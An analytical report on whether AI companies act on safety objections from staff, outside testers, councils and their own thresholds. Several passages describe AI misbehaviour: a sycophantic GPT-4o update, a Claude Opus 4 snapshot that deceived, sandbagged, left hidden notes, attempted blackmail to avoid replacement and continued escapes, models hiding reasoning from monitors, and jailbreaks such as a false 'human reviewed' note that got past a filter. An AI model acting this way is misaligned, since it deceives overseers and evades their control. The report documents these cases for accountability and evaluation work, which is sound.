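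OpenAI had to decide whether its reviewers' impression, which nobody had measured, was reason enough to hold back an update with good scores. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users, and has not named the person who made the decision. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was obvious, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since called the launch "the wrong call".

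OpenAI's review process gave the testers' warning no formal weight. A bad result on the main safety evaluations could block a launch, but those mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception more to track progress than to stop releases. Although staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, OpenAI had no launch test for it, so the testers had no failing score to cite.

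The good user numbers were also weaker evidence than they appeared. Models are trained with reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of answer more likely and others less so. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on earlier answers. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B test then judged the model partly by the same kind of clicks. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on such a test whether it has become more useful or just more flattering, so the test could not show which had happened. But executives could easily have taken it for independent proof that the testers were wrong.

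The testers' wording also made the warning hard to act on. Engineers couldn't know from "slightly off" what to repair, and an executive couldn't know when the repair was finished. If the testers had written that the model praised bad plans and agreed with angry users, someone could have checked the claim in an afternoon by giving the model 50 bad plans and counting how many it praised.

There is still a case for OpenAI's decision. If testers feel uneasy about ten of a company's next 20 updates and only one of the ten is harmful, acting on every warning would delay nine good updates to stop one bad one. If they feel uneasy about only two updates and one is harmful, the same warning is a much stronger reason to wait. OpenAI needed to know how often its testers' hunches had been right before to judge the warning properly, but its account of the decision doesn't include that figure. The company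 could also undo the update within days, which makes a mistaken launch less serious for the company, though not for a user who had already acted on the model's advice.

OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy to its launch tests and to let some volunteers try certain updates early. These changes give testers' impressions more weight, but OpenAI still decides which are serious enough to stop a launch.

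The main facts of this case are undisputed, partly because OpenAI is their only source. Companies rarely disclose that they overrode their own testers. OpenAI disclosed it after users had already seen the result.

### Objections that changed a release

The best evidence of successful internal objections also comes from OpenAI. The chair of its Safety and Security Committee testified to two formal requests for delay, and the company postponed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised concerns. Murati's insistence on a review of GPT-4 Turbo arguably counts too, although she was defending the process and had no known objection to the model.

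Microsoft once enforced its review rule only after a model had been published. In April 2024, its researchers in Beijing published a model called WizardLM-2 without completing a required safety step, and Microsoft took it down, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. Microsoft's rules required approval from what an employee called the company's Deployment Safety Board, which checks whether a model will do things like produce violent or disturbing content. There was no finding to override because the check was incomplete, but Microsoft treated that as reason enough to withdraw the model, whether or not it was dangerous. This was stricter than its reported conduct over the test in India, perhaps because disciplining a research group is easier than delaying a flagship product.

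In August 2025 Microsoft also limited its release of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk's Grok 4 AI Model* (Harikrishnan, 2025) reported that Microsoft offered a restricted preview on its cloud service rather than opening the model to all customers. Safety concerns seem to have changed the decision. But Microsoft was distributing another company's product, and a distributor loses less by waiting than the developer does.

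An older example shows why executives may doubt that holding a model back does any good. In 2019 OpenAI judged GPT-2 too dangerous to release publicly. According to The Decoder, the announcement brought OpenAI a lot of attention, and two students matched the model's performance within months. The Decoder treats the episode as evidence that safety warnings can serve as marketing. Even if the concern was sincere, the delay could protect the public only until someone else built an equivalent model.

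Anthropic says it delayed pre-training a recent model, the first and longest stage of building one, to improve security. This was a delay in development, and the company has not said whether anyone inside had objected to the original schedule. The delay suggests that safety can affect Anthropic's timetable, but it doesn't show an executive giving way to a reviewer.

### The staff warnings of November 2026

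On November 24, 2026, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful unreleased models can be safely released. More than two dozen sources described the dispute, which has not yet led to a decision. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that some appeared to hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

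Some employees think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and give outsiders only limited access through products. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profits first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The Hugging Face break-in shows that Anthropic is right about this, since an unreleased model was responsible. A chief executive could therefore accept every recommendation against release, go on using the model inside the company, and leave much of the danger in place.

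Unlike a formal safety finding, these warnings come from anonymous sources, who have not publicly identified a model, a failed test or a planned release that they want the companies to stop. Outsiders cannot tell whether the sources include the people responsible for reviewing releases. But more than two dozen people, some inside the two companies and some outside, are unlikely to share a private grudge, and neither company denied that the debate was taking place.

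OpenAI's staff had a recent reason to stay anonymous. At the start of October, the company fired three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The three deny acting outside their job mandates, and one says the company told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organizations. In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) present the firings as a warning about self-regulation. They are not neutral, since they help AI whistleblowers. OpenAI, for its part, has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge its accusation. No report connects the firings to an objection to a particular release.

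By early December, neither company had announced what it would do with the models. If a company releases a model while the same staff still object, its executives will have overridden them. A release alone would not prove this, because engineers may find better safeguards first.

### The cases by outcome

| Outcome | Case | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Heeded | Two delays requested by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Which models, and what changed |
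| Heeded | GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | How long executives would have waited |
| Partly heeded | GPT-4o's voice feature, 2024 | Whether staff complaints caused the delay |
| Partly heeded | Grok 4 on Microsoft's cloud, 2025 | Who objected inside Microsoft |
| Overridden | Bing with GPT-4, 2023 | What the review panel had advised |
| Overridden | Complaints about the time for testing GPT-4o, 2024 | Whether more time would have revealed anything |
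| Overridden, then reversed | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Who made the decision |
| Bypassed | Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | When Altman knew |
| Bypassed, then reversed | WizardLM-2, 2024 | Whether the model was dangerous |
| Review probably held | GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | What the panel concluded |
| Advice never sought | OpenAI's directors on ChatGPT, 2022 | Whether any rule required it |
| Unknown | Two GPT-4 features reported as approved, 2022 | Whether OpenAI released them |
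| Open | Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 | Whether the companies will release them |

None of these cases clearly shows an executive releasing a model after reading a formal recommendation against release from the company's own safety panel. The closest are the launch of Bing, where the warning came from another company, and the 2025 update, where it came from testers who could not say what was wrong. Clear overrides may be rare, or companies may keep them secret. The GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o cases also suggest that executives seldom have to reject a panel's advice, because they can question whether a review is necessary or set the launch date before testing starts.

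## What became of the advice of outside testers and expert councils?

Outside advisers have given AI companies blunter advice than the companies' own safety panels are publicly known to have given. In the best-known example, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, to examine an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 (a copy saved partway through training). Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it.

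### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Apollo tested whether the snapshot would deceive or sabotage the people in charge of it when doing so helped it reach a goal. The scenarios were fictional, and most began with a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) that directed it to pursue some goal "at any cost". According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card, the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. It tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. It could also do badly on purpose when it learned that a high score would lead to its withdrawal.

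Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But the snapshot schemed so often that Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally."

Anthropic's staff had already seen similar behavior. They traced most of it to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful system prompts. While investigating, they found that they had accidentally left out the only set of training examples that contained such prompts. They didn't think this was the whole cause, so they made several kinds of changes to the model's training. The changes seem to have worked, at least on Anthropic's own tests. In one test, a system prompt told the model to help sell sham medical products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the released model complied about as rarely as previous Claude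 models.

Anthropic had no Apollo test results for the released model. It inferred from its own automated tests of similar scenarios that the model now behaved roughly like other deployed models. One contributor to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it strange to hire Apollo, receive such advice and then not hire it again for the final version. The contributor also thought that companies that neither admit such risks nor try to reduce them were far worse.

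*Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a post on the LessWrong forum, gives a technical reason for a second round of testing. When testers keep running into one obvious fault, they have little time to look for others, and they may blame it for behavior that has a different cause. If so, Apollo could have learned more from the repaired model than from the snapshot. The post still describes the released model as quite unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

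Some worrying behavior remained. Anthropic ran a test in which emails revealed that an engineer was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84 percent of trials, even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing its values. The test left it no other way to avoid being replaced. The released model would also usually continue an escape from Anthropic's servers if it believed one was already under way, and Anthropic added training against this only very late. The company did not see an immediate threat, because the model rarely started such attempts and the company trusted its security to stop them.

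It is probably fairest to say that Anthropic partly heeded Apollo's advice. Taken literally, the advice was about the snapshot, and Anthropic released a different version. But a company would be unlikely to release an unfinished snapshot anyway, and Anthropic already knew about the main fault. It repaired the fault behind most of the advice, then judged for itself whether the repair was good enough. Any developer can do the same, because a model keeps changing until release and an objection to an earlier version may no longer apply.

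Anthropic published Apollo's summary, including the advice against deployment, which is how the advice reached news reports such as Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025).

### Eleven of 22 recommendations

A review of OpenAI's gpt-oss models includes a count of the recommendations the company declined. OpenAI released the models in August 2025 with open weights, which means anyone can download and modify them. The company cannot recall them or add safeguards to downloaded copies, so before the release it wanted to know whether an attacker could retrain the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to reach the High threshold for biological and chemical dangers or for cyberattacks.

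To imitate an attacker, OpenAI's researchers trained a copy of the model to comply with dangerous requests, trained it further in biology or hacking, and tested the result. They asked three outside reviewers to criticize this method: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models; SecureBio, which works on biological risks; and an individual expert, Daniel Kang. The reviewers saw a draft of the research paper, details of the training data and results from a trial run on another model, and they had an hour to question the researchers.

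OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the totals, from which the numbers for the less urgent recommendations follow.

| Reviewers' label | Made | Acted on | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| High urgency | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Lower or no stated urgency | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| All | 22 | 11 | 11 |

Several of the changes were substantial. OpenAI built a new test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures, using material that wasn't online, so the model couldn't have memorized it. It trained the attacker's version of the model on more examples of that task. It also separated the questions a model refused to answer from those it couldn't answer, since an attacker can train away a refusal.

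OpenAI explained why it declined three of the high-urgency recommendations:

- A reviewer wanted every test to give the model several attempts and keep the best one. OpenAI had partly done this elsewhere and expected little from running everything again.
- A reviewer wanted OpenAI to stop using ProtocolQA, an older test of troubleshooting in the laboratory, to decide whether a model had reached the threshold, because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test measured something its other tests missed, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.
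- A reviewer proposed a comparison to show how far an open model could help someone whose requests a closed model refused. OpenAI said its closed models already answered nearly all the harmless stand-in questions used in these tests, so the comparison would reveal little.

The first and third are ordinary technical judgements that another researcher could check. The second matters more because it concerns how OpenAI decides that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's model card gives no reasons for declining the other eight recommendations.

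METR, which made 17 of the 22 recommendations, published its own account (METR, 2025) after OpenAI reviewed and approved it. OpenAI counts nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's table shows eight. The counts probably differ because of a recommendation to set clear criteria for classifying a model as High, which METR considers only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

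METR had reason to ask because an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. A single test could therefore have decided whether OpenAI classed a model as High. The reviewers helped OpenAI measure the model's abilities more accurately, but they could not see what score would have counted as too dangerous.

The 75 percent adoption rate for urgent advice is approximate because the two published counts don't quite match. METR labeled six of its recommendations as high urgency, and the other two reviewers can have made only five recommendations between them. That makes at most 11 high-urgency recommendations, but OpenAI counts 12, so METR and OpenAI must have counted or labeled them differently.

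OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. Advice had to concern catastrophic risk and ways of testing for it, and OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. Even within these limits, OpenAI adopted only two of METR's six proposals for further tests, compared with five of its seven recommendations on drawing out the model's full abilities. An adoption rate of 50 percent under these limits may not carry over to more demanding advice.

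METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the models, and was not asked to. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High threshold. The 11 declined recommendations therefore do not amount to 11 objections to the release.

### Faults that government testers found

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models under voluntary agreements with the companies. In May 2025 the British institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for two unreleased products, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on a range of forbidden requests. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the testers attacked them again, and the two teams met about once a week.

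By the time GPT-5 came out in August, the institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed a set of configuration errors in the product that let harmful material in or out without triggering its moderation system. It also retrained some of the filters and changed how it enforced its policies. OpenAI does not say how many of the reports led to a fix. The institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that by the end only sophisticated techniques could get past all of them.

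Unlike Apollo, the British testers attacked the repaired version, so their favorable view is based on more than the developer's assurance. They also had help that criminals wouldn't have, because OpenAI gave them versions of its models with some safeguards removed and let them see the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations.

Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the filters that protect its Claude models from jailbreaks. Testers found that they could get past a filter by adding a note falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched the flaw. It redesigned the safeguards after a more elaborate jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped only that version of the attack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) dates the faults only as "both before and after deployment", so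 outsiders can't tell which ones the company repaired before a launch. When Anthropic published the account, it was still using another successful attack to improve its defenses.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, but made its best-documented discovery, the two most serious weaknesses, after the product was released. Its testers at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit the weaknesses. The testers then combined them with a trick for hijacking the AI agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed both weaknesses within one business day.

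In a later case at OpenAI, the British institute needed only six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyberattack request the company had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from confirming that the final version worked.

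Most of this evidence comes from the companies. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, credited the center's research with concrete security improvements but referred readers to the companies' posts for details. The UK AI Security Institute also referred readers to the companies' posts, which may be selective.

### OpenAI's well-being council and the "adult mode"

Expert councils usually advise on whether a product is a good idea, which is harder to test. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults, starting in December. He stood by the plan when critics attacked it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (2025).

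Press reports say that OpenAI's council of eight outside experts on well-being unanimously opposed an erotic version of ChatGPT in January 2026, and that OpenAI kept working on it. The company shelved it indefinitely in March. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws largely on the Financial Times, the advisers' main concern was unhealthy emotional attachment with serious consequences for mental health. One adviser warned that ChatGPT could become a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI was then facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

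The feature has apparently not returned. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported on September 6, 2026, that it still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's restrictions on erotic content remained.

The council can explain at most part of this, because OpenAI had already missed its December launch date before the reported vote in January. The engineers also struggled to reliably get sexual content from models that OpenAI had trained to avoid it. When they used training data with sexual content, the models also described illegal acts, including incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out.

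Age checks were another obstacle. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with AI instead of asking for identity documents, and in internal tests the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. The published figure doesn't show how many of the errors treated children as adults. If the system misjudged minors at the same rate, it would let in 100,000 of every million minors who used ChatGPT.

Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", and The Next Web suggests that their objection may have been decisive. OpenAI was also dropping other consumer projects. In the same week it announced the end of Sora, its video generator, and it planned to move resources to robotics and software agents. Some employees also doubted that the feature fitted the company's mission.

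OpenAI's stated reason is the best evidence that the council mattered. The company said it would study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on the product, and the advisers had similar concerns. But this may only have been the one of several reasons that made the company look best. The council probably strengthened a case that engineers and investors were also making. Its opposition did not stop the work in January, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would have shelved a version that was easy to build and likely to be very profitable.

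### Axon's ethics board

In 2022, nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned over the company's plan for Taser drones in schools, which it had announced without asking the board. According to the members, a few weeks before the announcement a majority of the board had recommended against even a much narrower idea, a trial in which police would use such drones. Axon paused the project at about the time of the resignations.

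Axon went ahead against the spirit of its board's advice, then retreated within days, after the dispute became public. The resignations and the wider criticism came so close together that nobody can say which made the company retreat. Either way, the board's original recommendation had not been enough to stop it. Resigning in public put more pressure on Axon than voting in private had, but board members can resign only once, and afterwards the company has fewer internal critics to warn it about the next product.

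OpenAI took longer than Axon to retreat from a plan that its advisers opposed, and as far as public accounts show, there was no mass resignation. OpenAI also had other problems with its product that Axon, whose drones were still being planned, had not yet faced.

### Is it easier to fix a fault than to cancel a launch?

A simple count of outcomes suggests that companies accept advice not to launch more readily than advice to fix a fault. One would expect the opposite, because a repair lets them keep the product. OpenAI declined half of the recommendations on gpt-oss, all of which concerned its methods. But Anthropic didn't release the snapshot that Apollo had opposed, OpenAI shelved the adult mode, and Axon paused its drones.

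But it isn't clear that the advice alone stopped the launch in any of those three cases. Anthropic already knew about the snapshot's main fault, OpenAI had investors and technical problems to consider, and Axon was facing public criticism. The count also leaves out any company that quietly rejected advice not to launch. By contrast, CAISI got ChatGPT Agent repaired in a day without resignations or headlines. The evidence therefore supports the expectation only weakly.

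A request to hold back a launch can work quickly if it comes from someone the company can't easily ignore. In 2026 OpenAI began the release of GPT-5.6 with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. It had shown the US government its plans and the models' capabilities, and the government asked it to limit the launch this way. The published explanation doesn't identify a fault that OpenAI had to fix first. An expert council can make the same request, but it can't use laws or contracts to press a company that refuses.

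How much OpenAI had to give up may explain these cases better than whether it was asked to fix something or cancel it. All three requests were for fixes. Fixing ChatGPT Agent took a day and made the product better for customers. Further tests of gpt-oss would have taken staff time shortly before a launch, and OpenAI adopted only a third of METR's proposals for them. Changing the criteria for a dangerous model could have affected later releases as well, and OpenAI put that off.

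Advisers who oppose a launch may therefore have more success if they identify a fault that the company can repair, as long as they can test the repair. Apollo's objection was largely of this kind, and Anthropic could address it while still planning a release. OpenAI could not resolve the well-being council's objection this way, because engineers can reduce the error rate of an age check but can't ensure that lonely people never grow attached to a product. OpenAI would have to give up the feature to satisfy the council, and so far it has said only that it will study the question.

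## Do companies keep to the thresholds they set themselves?

Outside testers and expert councils have to persuade a company each time to act on their findings or advice. Under a capability threshold, a finding that a model has crossed it should oblige the company to add safeguards, so that nobody has to argue for them a month before a launch.

Under OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, for example, a model reaches the High level if it can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then apply strong security controls during development and have safeguards against misuse in place before release. At the Critical level, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

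After a company sets a threshold, its staff still decide what the test scores mean and whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The company can also rewrite the policy, including the threshold.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had this ability, though it had not established that it did. Anthropic says the protections include filters that block dangerous content, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and tighter security.

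This was a precaution, but Anthropic had also written its policy to produce this result. Since 2024 the company had required itself to make the case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Under the version in force in May 2025, it could release a model with its older protections only if it could make that case. An inconclusive test therefore triggered the stronger safeguards, which it would not have done if the policy had required proof of danger.

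OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. By February 2026 this had become normal for its leading models. That month it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as its first High model for cyberattacks, again without definitive evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that the safeguards included automated monitoring and a scheme that reserved advanced abilities for trusted users.

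These are the clearest cases of thresholds working as intended, but in each of them the company could add the safeguards and still launch the product. Anthropic (2026) said when announcing a new policy that it had been able to introduce ASL-3 on its own and at reasonable cost, and that this might not hold for more dangerous models. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which judged the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". The cases are therefore good evidence that a threshold can get a company to pay for safeguards, but poor evidence that it would get a company to give up a model.

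Precaution also left open how high the risk is. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and competitors to act, but saying that it couldn't rule out the risk persuaded few of them.

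In September 2026, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and judged its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI had said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting it when it assessed Astra. This was not a breach, because OpenAI had not promised to finish the update first. The delay still matters, because a company that already has a valuable model at the Critical level has a strong reason to find the model's safeguards good enough.

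### GPT-5.3-Codex and a condition in the wrong column

Days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of ignoring its own framework on protection against misalignment. Misalignment here means a model acting against its developer, for example by deceiving staff, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. Nolan (2026) reports the allegation and OpenAI's response in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

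If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use of the model inside the company. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment.

OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. It also said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

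The condition OpenAI relied on appears in the column of the table that describes the risks of a High cyber model. OpenAI wrote there that, "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to get around monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. The next column lists the safeguards, including the instruction on misalignment, which has no condition attached.

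If the safeguards exist to deal with autonomous models, OpenAI's reading makes sense, because a model that can't act autonomously doesn't need them. But the framework's text supports that reading less well. Its entry on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High in any tracked category. Elsewhere, the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one of the arguments that can support the safeguards against misalignment, so OpenAI could have written the report and argued in it that the model was unable to act alone. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also rejected OpenAI's defence, saying of the wording that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

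The two sides also disagreed about how autonomous the model was. Nolan reported that OpenAI admitted it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had also lacked a definitive test for cyberattack risk and had assumed that the model was dangerous, but it did not make the same assumption about autonomy.

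Until January 2026, OpenAI's safety framework was a voluntary policy. Since then, California's SB 53 has required large AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and a violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. OpenAI could have amended the table before the launch. Instead, it explained the table in a document published with the model, after already relying on that explanation to decide on the release.

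After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, state attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have violated state and federal law. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) cites press reports that monitoring systems were disconnected in earlier tests and that an AI agent left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. These events suggest that the disputed safeguards for models inside the company were aimed at a real danger, but they don't prove that OpenAI misread its framework in February or that a different reading would have prevented the break-in.

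### What OpenAI changed in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI issued the disputed framework as a revision of an earlier one. It dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks, which had covered the risk that a model might manipulate people on a large scale, for instance to swing an election. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would stop testing for this risk before release. It would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring how people used its models.

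OpenAI's reason was that persuasion didn't meet its criteria. Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if all of these hold:

- Someone can describe a plausible way for it to cause severe harm.
- Tests can measure the relevant ability.
- The harm would reach the framework's very high bar for severity.
- The harm was not already possible with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

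OpenAI added that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions from society as a whole.

Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings and other institutes, said it ignored people who are easier to manipulate, such as children. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the company anonymously, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and vaguer than the danger of a biological attack.

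The defence is right about the testing. But OpenAI introduced the criteria in the same revision in which it found that persuasion did not meet them, so the criteria did little to constrain the decision. In May 2026 OpenAI again included harmful manipulation in a formal safety document, this one written to meet Californian and European rules.

OpenAI also changed its release limit. Goldman and Kahn note that it had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, but would now release one rated High if it had adequate safeguards. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. Still, the requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk is less precise than a grade on a published scale.

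Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized a less visible change. He said the new version of the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further for a particular purpose. The framework ordinarily exempts a model derived from one below the High threshold, unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in ability. This reduces repetitive testing, but someone must suspect a gain before anyone tests for it. Adler was still glad overall that OpenAI had updated the framework.

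### The clause about rivals

The same revision allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. The reasoning is that criminals would then use the unprotected model, so OpenAI's safeguards would prevent less harm while still hindering honest customers. To make the adjustment, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that the situation had changed, find that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the other developer.

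Critics saw the clause as an invitation to a race. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the company was signalling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone". The clause's conditions make it stricter than Marcus suggests. The weakest condition is probably the duty to remain more protective than the rival, since almost any safeguard is more protective than none. The condition that restrains OpenAI, if any does, is the finding about overall risk, and OpenAI makes that finding itself.

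A rival's release can also affect the decision when OpenAI doesn't invoke this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI has it consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The advisers could accept weaker safeguards because a competitor's model is already available. The framework requires OpenAI to acknowledge publicly when it adjusts its requirements, but not when the advisers consider baseline risk in an ordinary assessment.

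### Anthropic's promises to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing training as well as release. As quoted by PC Gamer, it required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. The May 2025 policy still required a model past the relevant threshold to have the ASL-3 safeguards before release, but it allowed for interim steps if those safeguards weren't ready.

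The effect of the February 2026 revision is clearest for models that could help a well-funded team create a new biological weapon. The new policy recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong argument that even such a team couldn't reliably break the safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic itself promised to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to propose policies for detecting and responding to such threats early. It wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

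Some promises to delay survived, but they depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in February as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
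| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Delay until it matches or exceeds their protection |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | None |

The last row isn't in Anthropic's policy, but it follows from the others. People who worried about a race valued the old promise because of this situation, which is also where keeping the promise would have hurt Anthropic most. In the other rows, Anthropic decides whether the evidence is clear or strong enough.

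The new policy added one restraint. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors' models create much of the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Otherwise, the two executives' approval is enough.

Besides the worry about falling behind, Anthropic said it revised the policy because the thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, governments had acted slowly, and it might be unable to build the strongest safeguards without help from others. It also said that keeping the promise in name, by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, would betray the policy's intent. Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

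Critics replied that people had relied on the promise. A commenter on Karnofsky's post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that outsiders should hold it accountable. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them no longer put any value on such promises from AI companies.

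Anthropic had the right to amend its policy, but if the commenter's account is accurate, its own staff had described the commitment as much firmer than the amendment clause made it. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared, pausing while careless competitors continued, "has not yet arisen". Changing the promise early was more honest than waiting until it became inconvenient, but it also means nobody will know whether Anthropic would have kept it.

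### The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Nine months after dropping the pause, Anthropic said it had met one of its most serious thresholds, which concerns AI that automates AI research. Such a system could improve models so quickly that other dangers arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

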